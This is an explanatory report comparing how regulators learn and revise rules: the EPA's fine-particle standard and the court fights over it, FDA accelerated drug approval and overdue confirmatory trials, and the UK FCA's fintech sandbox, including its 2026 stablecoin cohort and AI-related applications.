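The review that ended in December 2020 left the annual PM2.5 limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Some members of the advisory committee thought the link between fine particles and death was still too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to recent findings of harm below 12. The Administrator looked at the average pollution level reported in each of the main American studies. The mean of those averages was 13.5, above the limit, and he concluded that the limit was protective enough.

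The EPA reopened the question in 2021, after a change of president, and published a supplement covering newer studies in 2022. A largely new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. Two people served on both committees, and one of them switched from supporting 12 to opposing it.

In March 2024 the agency lowered the limit to 9, just below 9.3, the lowest long-term average in the key American studies. The new number came partly from new evidence and partly from a different reading of it, since one Administrator had relied on the average across studies and the next relied on the lowest figure. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears all challenges to national air standards, upheld the decision in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) but noted that 9 was not the only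 number the evidence could support.

Before that ruling, the Trump administration dismissed the advisory committee's members in January 2025, as The Hill reported in *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. In November the EPA asked the court to strike down its own 2024 rule. It argued that the Act allows a revision only after a thorough review, which the 2022 supplement was not, and that the agency should have considered costs. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that winning would have let the agency avoid proposing a change and taking public comments. The limit would have gone back to 12 without any new assessment of the evidence.

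The court refused unanimously on 26 June 2026. It held that the Act requires a thorough review every five years but also lets the EPA revise a standard sooner on the basis of the most relevant studies. It reasoned that requiring a full review each time would keep the agency from responding promptly to new science. In July a federal court in California ordered the EPA to identify the areas that violate the new limit by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The new deadline is a year later than the original, and states must plan their pollution cuts after the EPA has identified the areas.

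On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The states argue in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that scientific uncertainty and compliance costs both grow as limits tighten, so early revisions need as much care as scheduled ones. They add that average PM2.5 levels had already fallen by 43 per cent over two decades, to 7.6 micrograms per cubic metre, and that wildland fires are the largest single source of PM2.5.

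The ruling could also help an Administrator who wants a looser limit. A lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) observed that the current EPA may now reopen the standard without a thorough review, although it would still have to justify any new limit on health grounds.

A review depends heavily on who reads the evidence. The Administrator appoints the advisory committee, and *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Lee Zeldin filled its empty seats without appointing any academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee. Counting from the December 2020 decision, the next thorough review was due at the end of 2025, when the committee had no members.

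### What a fast-moving technology could borrow

A regulator of almost any technology could set a review date that outsiders can enforce in court, and keep a written list of open questions with money to research them. It could also put staff who do not run the programme in charge of the evidence, and retain the power to act early on a few important studies. These measures cost little compared with the rules they inform.

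This timetable would not suit technologies that change quickly. A nine-year review works for particles because researchers are still studying the same size, 2.5 micrometres, as in 1997, so old studies remain useful and new ones add to them. A software product may change many times before researchers finish studying its first version.

Air pollution is also unusually easy to observe. The EPA publishes results every year for each qualifying monitoring site, and researchers can compare people who breathe different amounts of the same pollutant. For many new technologies, the firms that sell the product hold the data, and if a product reaches everyone at once, researchers have no non-users to compare with its users.

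Excluding costs would be harder to justify when the regulator also needs to learn about a technology's benefits. It can also leave officials unprepared for a rule's practical effects. Dutch officials applied the European air quality limits strictly to building projects. They did not at first consider the high economic costs or foresee how strictly judges would enforce the rules, and they later had to reconsider their approach.

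Aviation's form of planned adaptation may suit fast-moving technologies better than scheduled reviews do. The safety board keeps investigators ready to go to an accident and also studies near misses, so it gathers evidence as failures happen. This works because a plane crash is obvious and has a cause that investigators can trace. The same method would not have detected the harm from fine particles, which raise the rates of diseases that people already get.

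## Medicines approved on early evidence and studied afterwards

Drug safety monitoring was another of the five programmes that McCray and colleagues counted as planned adaptation, though they called it a weak form. Unlike the EPA, drug regulators can license a product early and require its maker to pay for the studies that will show whether it works.

### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) traces the main American drug rules to crises. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove safety and efficacy in trials before selling a drug. Those trials took years, longer than many people with AIDS could expect to live. In 1992 the FDA responded with accelerated approval.

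An ordinary approval usually rests on a clinical endpoint, a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour, changes sooner, and researchers expect it to predict the clinical result. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, stress that a correlation between the two is not enough, because a drug that improves the surrogate must also improve the patient's outcome. Researchers have good evidence of this for LDL cholesterol and heart disease, so a drug that lowers LDL can get ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the disease must be serious and patients must have few other treatments. The company must also run a confirmatory trial.

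Surrogate measures, such as tumour growth, can help predict a drug's benefits but reveal little about its harms. In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials did not find the same delay, and patients given the drug did not live longer, partly because the treatment itself killed some of them.

The agency has also accepted very weak surrogates. Children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, make too little of the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 per cent of normal to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the agency approved Sarepta's drug Exondys 51 although dystrophin in the trials stayed below 1 per cent. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

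### Europe's conditional authorisation and adaptive pathways

The European Union has offered a similar route, called conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. A conditional licence lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it while it completes the required studies. An American accelerated approval, by contrast, stands until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then tried an approach closer to a pilot. Its "adaptive pathways" scheme was a form of adaptive licensing in which the first approval covered only the patients likely to benefit most. Supporters told IRGC's 2016 conference that this left the standards for judging benefit and risk unchanged. A company on the scheme would have to produce good results to reach more patients, whereas American accelerated approval opens the market to every eligible patient at once, so the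 company mainly stands to lose a market it already has.

The EMA ran its pilot of staged approval from 2014 to 2016. It reported receiving 62 proposals from companies and taking fewer than a third of them forward for detailed discussion. Critics doubted the plan for collecting evidence after the first approval. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, objected that companies had offered no convincing way to establish a medicine's benefit from data on routine care. The pilot showed that companies wanted early advice from regulators, insurers and patients together, but it ended before the medicines had gone through the stages, too early to show whether staged approval produces better evidence.

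### How often the promised evidence arrived

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), an internal watchdog, covers all 278 drug applications that the FDA's drug centre had approved through accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. Many of those trials were not yet due, but 35 of the 104 applications had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

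Later studies count approved uses, called "indications", because one drug may have several. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* covers every field of medicine. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers cancer drugs in Medicare. *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a review by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, reports the results of a third study, which followed 46 cancer indications for at least five years.

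| Accelerated approvals | Number | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medicines, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 (54%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) | Friends of Cancer Research |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) | Naci and colleagues |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | IntuitionLabs |

Roughly one approval in five failed in the two cancer groups, and a few remained open after five years or more. A confirmatory trial can also meet a company's legal duty without showing whether the drug lengthens patients' lives. Naci and colleagues report that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial also used a surrogate endpoint. They cite earlier work in which drugs had lengthened patients' lives in only 20 per cent of the cancer indications that the FDA judged confirmed between 1992 and 2017.

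One analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite found that the average time from accelerated to full approval in cancer fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the slowest recent cases have not yet reached full approval and so are not counted. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, still found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was nearly five years late.

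### Aducanumab, from approval to withdrawal

Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing plaques of a protein called beta amyloid from the brain. Its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether patients declined more slowly. The FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval, using plaque removal as the surrogate.

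Critics objected to the use of accelerated approval as well as to the weak data. The pathway exists for drugs whose clinical results have not come in yet, but aducanumab's had, and the advisers had found them inadequate. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave the company until 2030 to report on a new trial.

Medicare then said it would pay for antibodies of this type only where patients' treatment also produced evidence, a condition the FDA had not set, because nobody knew whether clearing plaque helped patients. Medicare had normally paid for drugs once the FDA approved them, so critics accused it of taking over the regulator's job. The decision hurt Biogen severely because most people with Alzheimer's in the United States are old enough to rely on Medicare. The company eventually dropped the drug and ended its confirmatory trial, ENVISION,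 and the approval lapsed in November 2024.

Aducanumab was therefore on the market for more than three years without producing the evidence expected when it was approved. Lecanemab, a similar antibody, received accelerated approval from the FDA in January 2023 with the same duty to confirm its benefit, but results from its large trial, CLARITY AD, were already available. The agency converted the approval to a full one that July.

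The case prompted a congressional investigation and a broader inquiry by the inspector general. It also led Congress to change the rules at the end of 2022, before the inspector general's inquiry had finished. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 drugs and found problems with the FDA's decisions on three of them.

### Why an approval is hard to take back

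Most companies give up a failed approval when the FDA asks. Only three have ever contested a withdrawal, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. By doing so, Genentech kept Avastin on the market for breast cancer for another 11 months, and the maker of Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, kept its drug on the market for another 30. The FDA had approved Makena in 2011, a later trial found no benefit, and the drug came off the market in April 2023.

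Once a drug is on sale, the missing evidence also becomes harder to collect. Patients who can get a medicine from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. Some trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is kinder to them but makes any difference in survival harder to detect.

Results are often ambiguous too. The FDA approved Ocaliva for a rare liver disease in 2016. By 2024, trials had not shown that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, but a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials suggested that it did. The agency refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after further safety concerns arose, it asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug.

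Patients may fight for a drug that has failed its trial, especially if they have no other treatment. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that cost $3.2 million per patient, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, against 1.9 for those given a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Parents pointed to faster times for standing up and walking ten metres, which the trial had not been designed to test, and the FDA granted full approval for children who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency told Sarepta, the manufacturer, to stop shipping the drug. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for children who could walk. In January 2026 it removed the approval for patients who could not.

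Insurers generally have to pay for whatever the FDA has approved, so when they doubt that a drug works, they make it hard to obtain. This frustrates doctors and patients who believe the drug works, and it produces no evidence about whether they are right.

### The 2022 reform

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress every six months instead of every year. The Act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and an FDA council to keep the agency's decisions consistent.

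The case for starting confirmatory trials early is strong. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures showing that cancer drugs took an average of 3 years to convert to full approval if the trial was already running and 4.9 years if it started later. Companies that start early may also have better drugs or more money, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But recruitment is easier before launch, as manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

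The new withdrawal procedure has been used in one contested case. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so. In the drug's confirmatory trial, deaths had been more common among patients who took it.

The law lets the FDA decide when to use its powers, which Feldman, interviewed in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023), called "discretionary rather than mandatory". *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft FDA guidance, explains how the agency would judge whether a trial is underway. The company should have a realistic completion date, have made progress towards it and have begun to enrol patients. The agency would rarely grant exceptions.

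In September 2025, the FDA made an exception to its new policy calling for confirmatory trials to be under way before approval. It approved Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The drug's maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had sought approval for years and needed it to fund the confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that comes with some approvals and entitles the holder to a faster FDA review. The FDA gave Stealth until early 2026 to begin enrolment.

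### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has become quicker to withdraw approvals for cancer drugs that fail. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 more by early 2026. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew an approval for Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, on 30 September 2026 after the LAGOON trial failed to show longer survival. The drug remains available for a separately approved use.

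In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would compare the surrogate endpoints used in past approvals with patients' later outcomes, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). Such a review would teach the agency about its approval rule as well as about individual drugs, because the combined results of dozens of confirmatory trials, each testing one medicine, could show which surrogates are reliable.

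For rare diseases, the agency has moved towards requiring less evidence. It drafted a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to very small numbers of patients, which two University of Pennsylvania scholars commented on in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would "reimagine" how it regulates rare disease therapies and review them more flexibly (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). This is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier statement, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that it would not grant accelerated approval where a proper confirmatory trial was infeasible. Such a trial will often be infeasible in a disease with 150 patients, so someone will have to specify what other evidence the company must provide, and by when.

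The FDA commissioner who will make these decisions may not be in place for some time. The White House withdrew its nominee in November 2026, and Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, expects the next candidate to face a Congress under Democratic control.

### Is early access worth the price?

The best argument for accelerated approval is that it has brought some important drugs to patients sooner. It brought early HIV medicines to patients who would otherwise have died waiting, and later imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck estimates that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it would have through ordinary approval. One study estimated that early access to cancer drugs had added a total of 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022.

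Naci and colleagues compared gains like these with their cost. They estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients received cancer drugs early and gained 76,164 years of life in total, an average of about five months each. But three approvals produced 68 per cent of the gain, and fewer than half of the patients took a drug that lengthens life. About 17 per cent took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from about $26,000 for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

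These figures support both sides. Nobody could have known in advance which three approvals would matter most, and a stricter rule might have delayed those along with the failures. But the benefits do not depend on keeping failed drugs on the market. A regulator could keep early access and save much of the cost by getting trial results sooner and acting on them. Lower prices until a drug is shown to work would also help, and would give companies a reason to finish their trials.

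Some would go further and let patients decide whether to take a drug once it is shown to be safe. Nearly everyone Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed, in both industry and insurance, rejected this. Insurers might refuse to pay, so only the rich would get the drugs, and companies would have little reason to run efficacy trials. Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of the two Pennsylvania scholars, says in *What Happens if Post-Approval Studies Are Delayed or Do Not Show Benefit* that leaving the choice to patients "shirks an important obligation for FDA".

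### Watching for harm after approval

Even a completed trial can miss side effects, because it follows a fairly small group of fairly healthy people. Regulators therefore rely on reports from doctors once a drug is on sale. McCray and colleagues explain why doctors often don't send them. A busy doctor has to suspect the drug after seeing only one or two patients, doubt his or her own prescription, and take the trouble to write to the FDA. Regulators also learn almost nothing from these reports about how well the drug works.

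After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the FDA built Sentinel, a system that searches health records for signs of harm without waiting for doctors to report them. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, proposed a full review of every new drug's benefits and harms five years after launch, and a partnership between government and industry to fund the necessary studies. These proposals would have made drug regulation similar to air quality regulation, with scheduled reviews and funding for the research they need.

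The FDA can also order a company to study a particular risk. When it approved Tavneos in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts, it required a 300-patient study of safety risks, including liver damage. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the company had enrolled only 21 patients by autumn 2025. While the study was still enrolling, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver injury with a possible or probable link to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval.

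Tavneos had ordinary approval, so the problem is not limited to accelerated approval. A company that can already sell a drug loses little by studying it slowly, unless something it values depends on the result. Lecanemab's maker finished its trial before it had a product to sell, and Biogen lost its main customer when Medicare asked for evidence. A deadline in an approval letter had much less effect on either company.

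## The UK's sandbox for financial technology

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the UK, announced the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and admitted the first firms in November 2016. It wanted to help new firms reach the market, and to learn about their products before large numbers of people bought them. A start-up testing a financial product in the sandbox usually has to finish the test before it can sell widely, whereas a company with an approved drug can keep selling it while the study it promised runs late. Researchers have studied how the sandbox helped firms in some detail, but they know much less about what the FCA learned.

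### From application to exit

Start-ups, established financial companies and technology suppliers can all apply. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions:

- The product must fall within the FCA's remit and be intended for the UK market.
- It must be new, or clearly different from what is already on sale.
- It must benefit consumers, for example through lower prices or better security.
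- The firm must be ready, with a clear test plan, safeguards and the means to compensate customers if something goes wrong.
- The firm must need the sandbox. A firm that could answer its question without live customers, or that already has a supervisor at the FCA to ask, has a weak case.

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff spend two or three weeks deciding whether an application deserves a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then considers it, usually over 8 to 12 weeks, and firms cannot appeal if the panel rejects them. An accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it plan the test and apply for the permission it needs.

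A firm generally cannot carry out regulated financial activities in the UK without authorisation, and the sandbox does not remove this requirement. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) grants a restricted authorisation, which allows the firm to do only what it has agreed to test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guide lists some further tools. The regulator can explain how it would interpret a rule for a particular test, and it can waive or modify one of its own rules, though not national or international law. It can also promise in writing not to discipline the firm over the test, but customers can still make claims against the firm.

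Tests normally last about six months and involve a limited number of customers. The firm then has three months to submit a final report on the results, and it must apply to have the restrictions lifted before it can offer the product freely. The FCA keeps each firm's proposal confidential.

CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first year, and that 90 per cent of the firms that completed the first round of tests were moving towards a wider launch. One early participant offered interest-free advances on salaries, and another offered a platform for spreading money across many peer-to-peer loans. The FCA at first took applications only in fixed rounds, but it opened the scheme all year round after an independent review of the industry recommended this, according to King's *FCA opens up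 regulatory sandbox*.

Other governments copied the idea quickly. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* found 73 sandboxes for financial technology, or "fintech", in 57 countries by mid-2020, more than half of them created in 2018 and 2019. Governments have since set up sandboxes in other fields, and EU law now requires member states to provide them for AI. Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) cites an OECD figure of about 100 sandboxes of all kinds by 2023. Cross-border tests have been much harder to arrange. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, provided they met each country's criteria. Of the 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

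### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

The FCA picks firms with qualities that lead to success anyway, so the number of sandbox firms that succeed does not show that the sandbox helped them. For example, a sandbox firm might raise £3 million in the year before it enters and £3.3 million in the year after, while a similar firm outside raises £1 million and then £1.3 million. Both firms' funding grew by £300,000, so the sandbox probably added nothing. Comparing the two firms only after entry would suggest that it added £2 million, and comparing the sandbox firm only with its own past would suggest that it added £300,000.

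In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a 2020 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared changes in funding between firms already in the sandbox and firms that would enter later. They could do this because the FCA had admitted firms in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019. Both groups had qualities that the FCA was looking for. Over the two years after entry, firms raised 15 per cent more capital than those still waiting, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any rose by half. Comparing sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same increase in capital, 15.1 per cent. Sandbox firms also obtained more patents, and 75 per cent were still operating at the time of the study, against 60 per cent of the comparison firms.

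Comparing early and late entrants accounts for how the FCA chose firms, but not for when firms chose to apply. A start-up may apply just as its product becomes good enough to interest investors, or it may delay raising money until it can tell them that the FCA has accepted it. The economists found no observable differences between firms that entered at different dates. They also found that most of the increase in funding came within two to four quarters of entry. This is evidence against investors gradually discovering that these were good firms, which should have made funding rise slowly. It does not rule out delayed fundraising, which would produce the same sudden jump.

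The pattern of investment partly supports the idea that acceptance reassured investors. Small and young firms gained more, and the extra money came especially from foreign investors and people who had not backed the firm before, who would have known least about it. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed a case officer's advice less. As a further test, the economists compared different investors in the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that made the firm more attractive to all of them. This comparison can show which investors responded most, but not how much the sandbox added to the firm's total funding.

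The best comparison would be between firms the FCA narrowly accepted and firms it narrowly rejected, but nobody outside the FCA can make it because it does not publish the names of rejected firms. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random.

The survival figures are weaker evidence than the funding figures. Every firm was active when it entered the sandbox, so researchers cannot compare its survival with its own past. They can only compare it with other firms, which may have been less well prepared in ways that the FCA could see and the researchers could not. The FCA (2026) later reported that about 71 per cent of all past participants were still active in September 2026. This figure is preliminary and has no comparison group, and the FCA is still checking whether the firms continue to offer the products they tested.

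Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found less benefit to participants. They matched sandbox start-ups with others founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but there was no evidence that they improved after entering. They concluded that the sandbox mainly selects stronger companies. However, their fundraising sample contained only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched firms, and a 15 per cent increase would be hard to detect among start-ups, whose funding arrives in irregular lumps.

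Hellmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of benefits to firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more high-growth companies appeared in the same industry, and other companies there raised more money. They suggest that competitors can copy a regulatory solution once the FCA has accepted it. For example, the first regulated British equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy shares in small companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own understanding through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform afterwards knew that the regulator would probably accept the same method.

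Selection could affect this result too. The industries with at least one sandbox firm were only 5 per cent of the industries in the researchers' data on new companies but contained 51 per cent of the high-growth start-ups. The study measured changes within each industry, so the permanent advantages of these industries should not distort the result. But firms may be more likely to apply to the sandbox when their industry is starting to attract attention, and in that case new competitors would have followed even without a sandbox.

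### Allen's critique

Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, accepts that sandboxes help the firms that take part, but objects that funding and patents do not indicate whether customers are better off or whether financial regulation has improved. A firm could raise more money by selling a harmful product. Cornelli and colleagues, whom she quotes, also say that their results do not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall. Allen doubts that fintech has brought the public much beyond attractive apps, and argues that some firms make their profits by avoiding consumer protection rules that their competitors must follow.

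Allen also doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much, partly because of who applies. Firms that have designed their products to comply with existing law have no need to enter a sandbox, nor do firms that think the law does not apply to them. The regulator therefore learns about an unrepresentative part of the market. It also gets most of its information from the firms themselves, and it has a stake in their success because it chose them. Allen fears that officials will come to see the market as the firms do and will be reluctant to share bad news with regulators elsewhere.

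Allen cites two studies of how sandboxes have worked in practice. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. It concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test, often through an office that gives advice. The other study, by the law professor Douglas Sarro, found that Canadian securities regulators kept supervising crypto trading platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had harmed enough customers to attract public attention.

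Interviews with British firms support some of these criticisms more than others. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a dissertation chapter on the FCA's scheme, draws on interviews with 15 participating firms and six others. Several participants thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than the ordinary process. Some had expected to be exempt from normal requirements while testing and were surprised to need authorisation. Allen's worry that sandboxes weaken consumer protection therefore applies less to the UK than to schemes that suspend more of the law.

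The evidence better supports her point about advice. More than half of the interviewees said their tests mainly examined whether the product could work within the rules, rather than whether the technology worked. Firms usually settled those questions with the FCA before the test began, while negotiating their applications and test plans. Much of what the regulator learned probably came from these conversations, which an advice office could have held without a sandbox.

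### Looking for rules that changed

World Bank researchers defend sandboxes partly because they can provide evidence for new rules where existing requirements are unclear or missing, and because they improve officials' knowledge of the industry. The researchers are cautious about other benefits. Policymakers gave mixed reports about the effect on competition, and there was little evidence that sandboxes set up to serve people without bank accounts did so any better than other sandboxes. The researchers also say that the number of firms admitted, a common measure of success, is of limited use.

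CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* comes closest to a direct test of the learning claim. In 2019, the World Bank and CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, surveyed regulators and received 28 replies. Half of the respondents said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests or similar schemes, in areas such as crowdfunding, cloud computing and electronic money. But when CGAP's staff examined public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes, they saw little evidence of formal rule changes.

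Both findings could be true. The survey question also covered "similar initiatives", so a regulator that changed a rule after conversations in an advice office could answer yes. Regulators can also change how they interpret a rule without changing its text, and outsiders might not notice. But the respondents were judging schemes they ran themselves.

Several firms in the dissertation study said their tests had influenced the FCA's position on particular products, and FCA papers on cryptoassets refer to sandbox tests. It is hard to say more because the FCA did not set up its tests as experiments. It had no control groups and did not try different rules on different firms. Firms whose tests failed did not have to explain why publicly, so competitors and foreign regulators could not learn from them. According to the dissertation, officials might also give too much weight to a few unrepresentative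 tests when they write rules for a whole industry.

### The stablecoin cohort

In 2026 the FCA used the sandbox to test draft rules for stablecoins, which makes the sandbox's influence on the rules easier to trace. A stablecoin is a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, such as one pound. To keep that promise, the issuer holds reserves, called backing assets. The FCA published the draft rules for British issuers in 2025, and that November it invited firms to try them out before they became final.

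Twenty firms applied, and the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* notice on the cohort lists the four chosen: Monee Financial Technologies, ReStabilise, Revolut and VVTX. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* call for applications had asked firms to base their test plans on the draft rules about redemption, backing assets and how to offer stablecoins. Firms could test with live customers or with their own data, using permissions they already held. The FCA said the tests would begin in the first quarter of 2026 and help shape the final rules, which it published in June.

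In *Crypto Regime Stablecoin issuance* (2026), the statement that accompanied the final rules, the FCA attributes changes in three areas to the cohort and to responses to its public consultation.

| Subject | Draft rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers who hand back coins | Pay by the end of the next business day after a full request, completing identity and money-laundering checks in that time | Same deadline, but the time starts when the issuer receives the coins, after the checks |
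| Minimum easily sold reserves, for issuers that also hold less liquid assets | Based on a forecast of redemptions over the next 14 days, plus a margin for past forecasting errors | Based on the highest daily redemptions in the past 180 redemption days, with a floor of 5 per cent of reserves |
| Naming the firms that hold the reserves | Name them all | Name only those holding more than 20 per cent |

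The change to the reserve rule shows what a test can add to a consultation. Firms in the cohort told the FCA that the forecasts might burden small issuers more. A new issuer in particular has little history to base a forecast on, and under the draft rule each large error would have increased the reserves it had to hold in safe, easily sold assets. The final rule uses the issuer's past redemptions instead. If it has £100 million in reserves and customers redeemed 8 per cent on its busiest day, it must keep £8 million in short-term deposits or short-term government debt. A separate rule requires another £5 million in bank deposits that it can withdraw on demand. To partly make up for the loss of the forecasts, the FCA now requires issuers to do the calculation every redemption day instead of every 14.

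This is the clearest documented case of sandbox tests contributing to a British financial rule, but how much they contributed is uncertain. Nearly half of the 52 responses to the consultation on redemption opposed the draft, many because the deadline left too little time for checks, so the FCA might have made the same change without a sandbox. Consultation can produce such changes. Skadden's *FCA Finalises Core Rules for the UK Cryptoasset Regime* (2026) reports that the FCA cut one capital requirement for issuers from 2 to 1 per cent of the coins they might have to redeem, after respondents argued that the higher figure overstated the risk.

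The tests were also better at showing whether issuers could follow the rules than whether the rules would protect coin holders. The main danger with a stablecoin is a run, in which many holders ask for their money at once because they fear the reserves are inadequate. A few months of small tests are unlikely to include one. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, listed redemption under stress among the problems that drafting rules alone could not resolve, and noted that the FCA had not published a detailed test plan. Without a plan, outsiders cannot tell whether the firms simulated a run.

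All three changes helped issuers, as Allen might have predicted. But the FCA refused several things that firms had asked for. It kept the next-day deadline for redemptions of every size, and it rejected a wider range of reserve assets because riskier ones could make the coin's value less stable. It also kept the ban on passing interest from the reserves to coin holders, although firms had continued to raise the subject at events during the year.

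The FCA learned from the applications before any tests began. It had expected ten firms to issue stablecoins from the UK over ten years, but raised the estimate to 25 after it had eased the rules and 20 firms had applied to the cohort alone. The higher estimate helped push the estimated cost of the rules over the period from £9 million to £17.1 million, though the estimated benefits also rose, from £11.9 million to £22.1 million.

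The new regime starts in October 2027, and evidence about how the rules work across the whole market can come only after that. The FCA has promised to review the rules "in due course" but, unlike the US air quality programme, has set no date that outsiders could hold it to.

### Applications involving AI

AI is now the most common technology in applications to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, the FCA's advice service for firms that are not ready to test. The FCA reported in November 2026 that 37 per cent of applications involved AI, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Firms want to use AI to help people manage their money, give customers more personal guidance and handle payments for businesses. Across all technologies, 64 per cent of proposals included a product for retail customers, and about 70 per cent of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old.

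In 2025 the FCA also set up two schemes specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, which it runs with the chip-maker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and software for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market and want to work out with the regulator how to check that it behaves as intended.

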